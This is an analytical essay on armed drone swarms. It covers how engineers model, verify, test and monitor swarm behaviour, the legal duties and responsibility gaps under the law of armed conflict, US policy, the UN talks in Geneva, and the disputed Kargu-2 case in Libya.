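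Robots may also change their behaviour according to what they have seen. *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* models robots that switch between "red" and "green" tasks after estimating from recent observations how common each type is. Its equations replace the robots' separate memories with an average, which works as long as the robots' errors cancel out. The errors would not cancel out if smoke hid the same tasks from half the swarm.

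*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) tested equations that predict how swarms choose between two options. The basic equations matched only the general pattern of simulated robots' behaviour, so accurate numbers required adapting the equations to the particular robots. The adapted equations matched the simulations closely, and experiments with real robots followed the predicted trends.

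Counts also leave out where the robots are. The two-state equation gives the same answer whether the 80 searching drones are spread across a valley or crowded over one village. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* deals with this by replacing each count with a density at every location.

### A swarm trained to follow its equations

The physics-informed work that Jin and colleagues published in June 2026 uses density equations of this kind, with a separate density for each phase of a task. In words, each equation is:

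change in density at a place = net arrivals of robots heading for goals + net arrivals of robots spreading out from crowded spots + net gain from robots changing phase

Training penalised the neural network if the swarm's density or the robots' movements departed from the equations. The team then disabled some robots partway through simulated missions. Foraging robots kept delivering food, though more slowly. A circular formation lost its shape and then largely recovered it, and a chain of robots relaying messages weakened but stayed connected.

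Jin and colleagues also measured the gap between the swarm's actual density and the density that its equations implied. The gap stayed within bounds but grew when robots changed phase, squeezed into a corridor or reorganised after failures, which is probably when an operator would most want a reliable forecast. Part of the increase may come from the measure, which assumes that the swarm has more or less settled.

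The researchers calculated the expected density from the strengths the network chose for each effect as the robots moved, so the calculation was not a forecast made before the mission. A small gap between the expected and actual density shows that the swarm followed its equations given those choices, but not that anyone could have foreseen them.

The researchers also say that their density estimates become less reliable for small, sparse or fragmented swarms, and that the method still needs testing with mixed types of robot, in three dimensions and over long periods outdoors. A swarm of armed drones could face most of these conditions on one mission.

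### Checking every state of a model

An average is little help to a commander worried about the one mission in a thousand that goes badly wrong. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove whether a model of a system obeys a rule, such as "no drone ever enters the hospital grounds". In its most common form, model checking, a program explores every state the model can reach. If the rule can be broken, the program usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. Probabilistic versions calculate how likely this is.

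A swarm's behaviour is hard to predict because the swarm has so many possible states. A hundred robots with five possible states each have 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Konur, Dixon and Fisher report in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* that PRISM, a widely used model checker, can analyse models with up to 10¹⁰ states, which is enough for at most fourteen five-state robots.

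Konur and colleagues studied robots that search for food, grab it, deposit it, return home without any, or rest. They avoided the explosion by recording only how many robots are in each state. To count the possibilities, picture the hundred robots as dots in a row, with four dividers separating them into five groups. There are 104 positions in the row, and four of them hold dividers:

(104 × 103 × 102 × 101) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,598,126

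A computer can search that many states easily. But the shortcut assumes that the robots are identical and their positions do not matter, so any two could swap states without changing anything important. This assumption fails if drone 7 is about to attack beside an ambulance while drone 31 is searching an empty field.

Faults also make robots differ. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes a robot that worked except that its wheels would not turn, which kept the whole swarm from moving away. Adding a sixth state for "broken" raises the count to 96,560,646, which is still manageable, but adding positions makes the count unmanageable. If engineers divide the area into 100 squares and keep the original five states, each robot has 500 combinations of state and square, and even the counting shortcut leaves about 10¹¹⁶ possibilities.

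Checks that keep more detail have therefore covered only very small groups. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which the model stayed close to the robots' real program and could be checked only for fewer than four robots. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that earlier checks of the alpha algorithm, a simple method for keeping a swarm together, could not go beyond three robots on an 8-by-8 grid. The paper's own method records the robots' positions relative to one another, so that the same formation in two places counts once. On an 8-by-8 grid whose opposite edges join up, this can reduce the number of arrangements 64-fold, but adding one robot multiplies that number by at least 64.

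A swarm's behaviour can be "verified" using a greatly simplified model. Konur and colleagues proved that a swarm of 100 to 500 robots would never fall below 95% of its initial energy under certain conditions. But their model left out collision avoidance, moved robots between states according to averages, and rounded the results to whole robots. If 20 drones each have a 2% chance of leaving a state every second, an average of 0.4 drones leave per second. Such a model would round this to zero, so no drone would ever leave, although with those odds at least one would leave in about a third of all seconds.

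An army may also want a guarantee that does not depend on how many drones it launches. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used counting to check the alpha algorithm for swarms of any size, provided the robots all behave identically. Many swarms also make random choices, and Lomuscio and Pirovano show in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that no procedure can settle every such question for these swarms. Their method builds a looser model that allows everything the swarm could do and some things it could not. If the looser model is safe, so is the swarm as they describe it, but if the looser model fails, the swarm may or may not be safe.

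Engineers can sometimes prove more about a single drone than about a swarm, because they can check the drone's software directly. But drones that each obey their specification can still block one another's way. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) points out that it is unclear how best to connect a proof about one drone to a separate proof about the group.

### From simulation to real robots

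A simulator can include positions, collisions, wind and faulty sensors, but each run shows only one possible outcome. An equation can predict some things about a swarm, such as the average number of drones that are searching. Vega and Nowzari describe a view that people can discover emergent behaviour only if they "press play and find out". This view is too strong for such averages, but it is closer to the truth for the details that decide whether a particular street is safe.

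Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared simulations with real robots in a model cloakroom. Five robots wandered around an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers and taking them to a delivery area. They were supposed to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit and to enter the buffer around it only one at a time. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

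| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the buffer | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

Both simulators correctly predicted that the swarm would break the fire-exit rule, which is unsurprising because the robots moved at random and apparently had no instruction to avoid the exit. The simulators were much less accurate about how much the swarm would break the rule, and real robots crowded the buffer for four times as long as simulated ones. The real robots ran the same code as those in the detailed simulator, so the difference came from the physical world or from chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues thought the gap might shrink over many trials, but considered physical tests too expensive to check this.

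They also used the model checker PRISM, which found a case where a robot entered the forbidden zone. But they had built the PRISM model from simulation data averaged over the trials. Searching every state of that model cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator omits or the averaging removes.

Simple controllers seem to lose less performance than flexible ones when they are moved from simulation to real robots. In 2014 Gianpiero Francesca, Mauro Birattari and colleagues introduced AutoMoDe, software that designs a swarm's controller by combining ready-made behaviours into a small state diagram. They compared it with a method that evolves neural networks, and the networks lost more of their performance on real e-puck robots. The usual explanation is that a flexible controller can exploit quirks of the simulator that do not exist elsewhere.

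The comparison used small wheeled robots on simple indoor tasks, so it does not prove that every complex controller will transfer badly. Some learned policies have flown real drones without further training. Engineers can make successful transfer more likely by varying friction, delays and sensor noise between simulated runs, but this prepares the robots only for the differences the engineers included.

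### What test flights can establish

Suppose a swarm completes 60 test missions without a serious failure. If it really failed on 5% of missions, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%, but they cannot rule out a rate of 4%. For *n* missions without failure, the formula is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*

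| To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below | Missions needed without any failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the number of missions needed for the 5% level from 59 to 93. Launching more drones per mission does not reduce this number. One shared flaw can affect every drone on a flight, so sixty flights of a hundred drones each do not count as 6,000 independent tests.

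The test missions must also resemble the ones the army intends to fly. If the testers divide the 60 flights equally among rain, darkness, jamming, decoys and lost drones, each condition gets 12, and 12 flights without a failure only show that the failure rate in that condition is below about 22%. The conditions can also occur together, and if each is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 5% in every combination would take 1,888 flights without a failure. A software update or a retrained policy may make the results out of date.

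Testers can learn more from each flight by measuring near misses as well as collisions. The logs of the hundred-drone flight in Budapest recorded near misses that a count of collisions alone would have left out.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

These statistics apply only if future missions are like the tests, and an enemy has good reason to make them different. In the two-state example, 80 of the hundred drones were searching on average. If decoys raise a searching drone's chance of finding something to inspect from 2% to 8% per second, the average falls to 50, even though the drones are running the same program that the engineers tested. If jamming also slows the inspections, so that only 2% of inspecting drones finish each second, the average falls to 20.

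Enemy deception can also make a rare recognition error common. A recognition system that mistakes one object in a thousand for a target may look reliable in tests, but an enemy who discovers what that object looks like can build hundreds of copies. An enemy could find such an object by testing decoys on a captured drone until one worked.

Losing drones changes which of the remaining ones can communicate. If an enemy shoots down the few drones that connect two halves of a swarm, each half may keep working correctly but with different information. The halves might then attack the same target twice, or leave an area uncovered because each has assigned it to the other. Tests that remove drones at random are likely to underestimate this danger, because an enemy can look for the drones that relay the most messages.

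Planning for an opposing swarm is even harder, because each side's movements change what the other senses. Even if engineers count only how many robots are in each state, two swarms of 100 robots each, with five possible states per robot, have about 2.1 × 10¹³ combinations. That is about 2,000 times as many as in the largest models that Konur and colleagues mention. Engineers also do not know the enemy's program, which may change between battles.

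Model checking can handle part of this problem without an estimate of how often an enemy will take a given action. Lomuscio and Pirovano's models can include choices with no assigned probability, so that software can look for the choices with the worst outcome. Their examples include the jamming of a communication channel. This suits war better than assuming that jamming happens on, say, 10% of missions. But the result covers only the enemy actions included in the model.

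### Limits and monitoring in flight

Engineers can restrict where and for how long a swarm operates even if they cannot predict everything it will do. Vega and Nowzari want to combine swarms whose behaviour is reproducible with guidance from above, and compare this to a sheepdog guiding a herd. A shepherd can keep the herd in a field without predicting each sheep's path.

The simplest limit is a geofence, a boundary stored on each drone. The drone has to start turning back before it reaches the boundary. At 15 metres per second, it covers 7.5 metres if its software takes half a second to react, and another 37.5 metres while it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Adding 10 metres for possible position error gives a margin of 55 metres. Engineers can check this calculation for each drone without predicting how the group will move.

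The margin depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the drone's position estimate drifts by a metre per second, the estimate could be wrong by 600 metres after ten minutes. False satellite signals could cause a large error at once. A time limit offers some protection because the drone's clock keeps running when its radio fails. For example, a drone might have to break off its attack two minutes after it loses a reliable position estimate.

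A monitor is a separate program that checks whether a drone is following a set of rules and switches the drone to a backup routine if it breaks one. The monitor can be much simpler than the program it monitors, so engineers can check it more thoroughly, even if the drone runs a neural network.

Some rules are much easier to monitor than others. In the cloakroom, a robot needs only its own position to detect whether it has entered the forbidden zone, but it also needs information about the other robots to detect whether it is the second one in the buffer. A drone likewise needs information about other drones to follow a rule that no more than two may attack the same building, and jamming can cut off that information.

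Designers can sometimes turn a group rule into one that each drone can follow alone. For example, they might issue two digital permits for the building and allow a drone to attack only if it holds one. If a drone is shot down and its permit is lost, fewer drones attack, which is the safer error. But a drone must not keep a copy of a permit it passes on, so a lost message could destroy the permit. Lomuscio and Pirovano mention that researchers have found ways to verify some token-passing systems, whatever their size, so permit designs may also be easier to check in advance.

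Monitoring also takes time. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, warns that one member's error can grow as it spreads through a team, and that even a few seconds of checking information may be too long in a fast-changing operation. In five seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres and may send dozens of messages based on the error.

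The backup routine needs testing too. Landing is reasonable for a camera drone but may leave an armed one lying in a street. If jamming makes a hundred drones fly home at once, their return is also a swarm behaviour and carries a risk of collisions.

If a drone's sensors mistake an ambulance for a truck, neither a fence nor a monitor can reliably detect the error. Tighter limits on area and time can at least reduce the chance that an ambulance is there. If people enter an area at a rate proportional to its size, a swarm that operates within 2 kilometres of a point for 30 minutes will encounter an eighth as many new arrivals as one that operates within 4 kilometres for an hour. But it will also search only a quarter of the ground, so commanders may be tempted to relax the limits. Tests within the old limits would provide little evidence that the swarm is safe under the wider ones.

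## Who answers for an armed swarm, and what can outsiders check?

A commander who has studied every test result still has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful. The law of armed conflict applies to swarms as it does to other weapons, although no treaty deals specifically with swarms. The law imposes duties on people and states, not machines, so anyone who examines a strike has to work out who decided what, and what they knew at the time. This becomes difficult when the drones divide the targets among themselves after launch.

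### What a commander has to know

The law requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the fullest treaty statement of these duties. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept that the basic duties bind every state.

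Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

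| Duty | What the commander needs to know | What a swarm may settle after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What the target is and how reliable the identification is | Which object counts as the target, and whose report a drone relies on |
| Proportionality | Who is nearby, and what destroying the target would achieve | When each strike happens and how many drones take part |
| Precautions before the attack | Whether a better check or a less harmful weapon is available | Which drone attacks, with which sensor and warhead |
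| Calling off the attack | Whether the situation has changed | Whether a warning reaches the attacking drone in time |

The number of drones alone can affect whether an attack is proportionate. Suppose an enemy gun stands beside a house, and each drone that attacks it has a 70% chance of destroying it and poses the same risk to the family indoors. One drone gives a 70% chance of success, two give 91%, and three give 97.3%. The third drone endangers the family as much as the first but adds only 6.3 percentage points, less than a tenth of what the first added. If the drones cannot tell that the gun is already destroyed, a later strike may achieve nothing. A commander who approves the attack without knowing how many drones the swarm might send cannot weigh the harm against the advantage.

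The duty to call off an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong. One drone's camera might record children beside a truck that another drone is diving towards, without any person seeing the image. The law has no rule on whether one drone's recording counts as knowledge held by the whole swarm. A court would presumably ask whether the commander should have arranged for such a sighting to reach a person or to stop the attack automatically.

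Courts also judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge over the destruction of northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. A commander whose screen showed a 76% match could use a similar defence, even if the figure came from one doubtful sighting that had circulated through the swarm. Investigators would then have to look at whoever designed, tested and accepted the software that produced the figure.

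### Does approving a task approve each strike?

The law does not require a person to approve every explosion. An artillery officer orders a barrage without approving each shell, and a pilot who fires a salvo of Brimstone missiles does not assign each one a tank. How much a person has decided before the weapons are launched matters more.

If an operator selects six missile launchers on a screen and lets the drones divide the targets among themselves, approving the task is very close to approving the six strikes. But the drones still have to find the same six launchers when they arrive. If one launcher has moved and a drone attacks a similar vehicle instead, nobody has approved that strike.

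An order to destroy any launcher in a valley during the next 20 minutes leaves more to the drones, because the commander has approved only a description of the target. Suppose their software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. In a valley with 20 launchers and 20 other vehicles, the drones would attack an average of 18 launchers and 0.2 other vehicles, so about 1% of the attacks would be wrong. Under the same order, the same drones in a valley with 5 launchers and 200 other vehicles would attack an average of 4.5 launchers and 2 other vehicles, so about 31% would be wrong. To judge whether the order is lawful, the commander has to know roughly how many launchers and other vehicles to expect, and that information goes out of date while the drones search.

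When a commander orders a swarm to keep the enemy from crossing a river, the software selects even the type of target. The commander has judged the purpose of the mission but not any of the individual strikes.

Additional Protocol I forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as one. The drafters were thinking of bombers that flattened whole districts, which precise drones would not do. Still, the rule suggests that a commander should not merge separate targets just because one order covers them all. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 argued in 2016 that the legal idea of "an attack" needs limits in space and time. Otherwise an army could describe a week of strikes across a province as one attack and claim that a single human judgement covered all of it.

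A few precise strikes by a swarm in a small area may kill fewer civilians than a barrage that a person approved in every detail. This supports group approval only where the area is small, the time is short and the commander knows what is there.

It also matters who set the limits. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, compares two American air-defence systems. Before each mission, commanders write specific rules for how Aegis, a naval system, may operate, and a person has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Operators of Patriot, a land-based system, choose from several pre-programmed modes. Some analysts therefore argue that Aegis carries out the commander's intentions, and Patriot those of its designers and testers. An operator who selects "search and attack" from a swarm's library of behaviours is closer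 to the Patriot case, because the designers have already decided what the drones will look for.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of each robot in a swarm impossible and counterproductive, and conclude that human involvement must shift to the swarm as a whole. They distinguish command (the orders people give) from how the swarm distributes tasks and how its robots coordinate to carry them out. People take part directly only in command, but they choose the methods for the other two beforehand. They found no general method that explains how individual rules lead to group behaviour, but they reject the view that coordination between machines must leave people without control.

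### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody would be to blame for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He holds that people may fight a war justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths they cause, and he considers three candidates. Neither the programmers nor the commander who sends the weapon controls its choices once it is in use, and the programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly. He thinks blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

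He had in mind machines that learn from experience and act for their own reasons, which today's attack drones do not. A swarm of much simpler machines can create a similar problem. Suppose drone 8 reports an ambulance as a truck, drone 5 relays the report, and the swarm's bidding procedure assigns the attack to drone 3. Each program worked as its designers intended, and nobody programmed the drones to attack an ambulance, but the exchange between them led to that choice.

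Andreas Matthias had introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Longo describes how it looks in an organisation. The designers point out that they built only an early framework, the testers that the system met every requirement, the management that it relied on expert advice and the operators that the system acted by itself. He adopts a division by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish four gaps:

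- Nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- The people involved cannot explain to others why it happened.
- The public gets no explanation from its institutions.
- Nobody was sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent the harm.

Transparency can help with the second and third. It cannot make anyone culpable if everyone acted reasonably, and it prevents harm only if someone gets the information early enough to act on it.

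Lawyers often respond to Sparrow by citing command responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are responsible for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intentions.

Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for launching the swarm. They could succeed if the commander knew that about a third of the strikes in the second valley would be wrong and launched it anyway. A conviction would be much harder if the commander relied on a test report that turned out not to apply, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Blaming the commander becomes fairer as people get better at predicting a swarm's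 behaviour.

The absence of a guilty person is not always a gap in responsibility, though, because a soldier who takes every precaution and still mistakes a civilian for a fighter has committed no crime either. The state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons. Compensation would help victims and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks we owe it to the dead to hold a person responsible for their deaths.

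Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Longo uses Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the operator who, as the nearest human, absorbs the blame for a failure that many people helped to cause. He cites research listing what a supervisor needs for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator with three seconds to handle twelve alerts may have self-control and suitable intentions, but lacks the power and information. Adding an "approve" button would put that person's name in the log without giving them more of either.

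Longo suggests assigning duties before a mission, in proportion to what each person can do. Interface engineers would answer for showing uncertainty accurately on the display, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for the objectives and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. After a failure, he wants reviews to distinguish between overload or lack of skill, deliberate rule-breaking, and reasonable disagreement about the rules. For example, if an operator let an attack proceed because the display had merged three reports into one score, punishing the operator would leave the display's fault uncorrected.

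### Meaningful human control

Since 2013, campaigners and diplomats have used "meaningful human control" to mean that people must understand and influence a weapon enough to be responsible for its effects. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this requirement into two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If an ambulance pulls up beside a target, the commander has a reason to stop. The swarm tracks that reason if the ambulance's arrival would stop the attack, whether a person or the software detects it. A drone with its own pilot can fail to track it if the pilot is looking at a frozen image. A human in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for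 tracking.

The condition is harder for clever software to meet than it seems, because the reasons that matter in war are varied. Soldiers may be trying to surrender, a fighter may be too badly wounded to fight, or a crowd may have gathered for a funeral. A swarm would have to recognise each situation or refer it to someone who could. It would also have to pass the reason to the right drone in time. Otherwise, drone 8 could recognise a surrender and drone 3 could still attack before receiving the message.

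Tracing requires that, for every outcome, at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. With a swarm, one engineer may understand the recognition software and another the bidding procedure, while the commander understands the mission. If none of them can foresee how these work together, tracing fails, however complete the records are. An army could meet the condition by restricting a swarm to a size, place and type of mission for which somebody understands the group's behaviour.

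Critics doubt that the phrase can work as a rule. Verbruggen reports that even its supporters disagree about what it means. She prefers "human control", meaning how far people influence the outcome of a mission. She identifies four threats to it in swarms: operators can face heavy mental demands, controls and displays can be poorly designed, communications can be interrupted, and some swarms are unpredictable. The swarms with the greatest military appeal tend to be the hardest to control. She attributes this to the unpredictability of decentralised swarms and to the weaker sensors, radios and processors of cheap drones.

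Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be decades away, but small groups of cooperating drones reached combat in Ukraine sooner than that suggests. Her argument for acting early still holds, because defence projects rarely change course once years of money and prestige have gone into them. Her argument also covers unarmed swarms, since a false report from a scouting swarm can lead others to attack.

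Longo warns that an explanation achieves little without a reviewer who can examine it and a remedy if it is wrong. A button that blocks an attack is of little use if operators would be punished for pressing it. After the mission, someone outside the unit should be able to reopen the case and force a change to the software or the definition of a target.

Longo, who writes mainly about disaster response, also wants the people affected there to be able to challenge a system. A family that a drone has wrongly ranked as low priority can complain to a public body in its own country. This is harder in war, because a family on the other side of a front line usually has no institution to turn to, and the army it accuses holds the evidence.

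### The American directive

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires testing, and it requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways (AGORA, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, 2023). It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what levels are appropriate. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

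Whether a swarm needs senior approval depends largely on whether the directive classifies it as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service, while semi-autonomous ones generally do not.

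The six launchers on the operator's screen are clearly a specific target group. "All launchers in the valley" is less clear, because it could be a group the operator has selected or a description that leaves the selection to the drones. If the Pentagon accepted the broad reading, a swarm that found its own targets could avoid senior review. In 2012 the Pentagon also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle not select new targets if it loses contact. A swarm designed to keep fighting through jamming could comply only by limiting itself to the targets it already had.

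The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislative text that would require the secretary to report such waivers. Lawmakers would then know about a waiver, but the public and people in the country where the weapon was used might not.

The policy is also changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. In a letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy could manipulate autonomous weapons into harming civilians or friendly troops. The House Armed Services Committee also voted to have the Pentagon update the directive,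 but its bill would leave the Pentagon more discretion than a Senate bill would, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Neither bill was certain to become law.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of a weapon should cover the software that combines sensor reports and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. This definition suits swarms well because reviewers who examined each drone's camera, motor and warhead could approve every part without looking at how one drone's report becomes another drone's attack.

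### The talks in Geneva

Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Swarms were a minor topic. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recall that the chair, summarizing a 2016 meeting, said it was unclear how people could keep meaningful control over force in a future with swarms. In 2017, campaigners showed delegates a fictional film about mass attacks by tiny drones.

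The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. In 2021 its review conference ended with an agreement to keep talking. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to Newstes' *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), which cites Reuters.

The next review conference, in November 2026, went a little further. Governments gave an expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". But the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross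 regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

Around 100 countries supported the push for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, says that Russia also drew out the proceedings, and lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine took this position while at war and while using more of this technology than almost anyone else.

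A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. It probably drew more support because "instrument" is a looser term that need not mean a treaty.

China publicly supports a ban, but in a 2022 working paper it proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined partly by the fact that nobody can stop them once they have started. A swarm with a recall command could fall outside that definition, even though jamming can make the command useless. The same year, Britain promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording.

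The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. For swarms, negotiators would have to specify what must be predictable. Requiring only a forecast of the group's average behaviour would allow many swarms, but requiring a forecast of which vehicle each drone will attack would rule out most decentralised swarms that find their own targets.

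### What happened in Libya?

Enforcing any rule about who chooses targets requires evidence of who chose them. The best-known dispute over such evidence concerns the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya published a report on fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

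The panel did not quite say that an autonomous drone had attacked people, although many news organisations reported this as the first such attack. By December, Newstes mentioned "the first attack by autonomous drones in Libya" as background to the talks in Geneva. The panel's sentence covered both remotely controlled and autonomous drones, described what the Kargu-2 could do without showing which mode was in use, and did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. STM's chief executive said later that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

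STM had an obvious interest in denying the story, though it had also advertised the drone's autonomous features. The panel had no such interest but published no evidence to settle the question. The public record supports the claim that Kargu-2 drones were in Libya, but it neither establishes nor rules out that one of them chose a person to attack.

The usual kinds of evidence could not have settled it either.

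| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video from the ground | Where and when a drone struck, and how it moved | Whether a person or the software picked the target |
| Wreckage | The model, and sometimes the serial number and supplier | Which mode was active, unless the memory survived |
| Radio recordings | Whether a control signal was present near the strike | Whether an operator had chosen the target earlier |
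| Advertising and manuals | What the maker claims the drone can do | What the buyer's version did that day |
| Data from the control station | What the operator saw and ordered | What the drone did after losing contact |

The presence or absence of a radio signal does not prove whether a person approved a drone's attack. A drone can lose its link after an operator has locked it on to a truck, and a drone with a strong link may send back video while selecting its own target.

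No public evidence shows that the drones in Libya worked as a swarm. Investigating a swarm would have been even harder, because investigators would also have needed the records of neighbouring drones, and video could not have shown whether the drones were cooperating.

### Unpublished reviews

Investigators can also look for evidence from before the attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has its own review procedure. But the protocol does not require states to publish the results, and they rarely do. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

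A swarm also raises the question of when a change makes it new enough to need another legal review. After a lawyer approves a group of ten scout drones, engineers may add armed drones, retrain the control policy or raise the number to a hundred. Each change can alter how the group behaves, even if the aircraft look the same. Verbruggen stresses that reviews should take place during study and development, but a swarm whose software changes every month would need them throughout its life. An outsider who learned only that an army had reviewed "the drone" would not know whether the review covered the swarm the army used.

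Pressure to field weapons quickly may shorten reviews. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the order, the services also cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The order does not cover attack swarms, and ten days may be plenty for a simple jammer. If a government applied the same rules to swarms, reviewers would have to decide whether ninety extra drones or a new learned policy was a material change.

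Militaries can withhold even general principles from the public. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the document is unclassified but the public can read only the outdated 2018 edition. The new edition describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be accurate for present practice, but outsiders cannot check it against the doctrine.

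### Secrecy and sealed records

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some of this. An enemy who knew which features the recognition software uses could build better decoys or disguise real launchers. From mission logs, an enemy could learn where a swarm took off, which frequencies it used, how it reacted to jamming and how many drones it could lose before it stopped working. Even rules that protect civilians can be exploited, since an enemy who knew that a swarm never attacks within 50 metres of an ambulance could park one beside a gun.

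The same secrecy can hide negligence. An army may refuse to release a log because it would expose a radio frequency, but the log may also show that an operator ignored a warning, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

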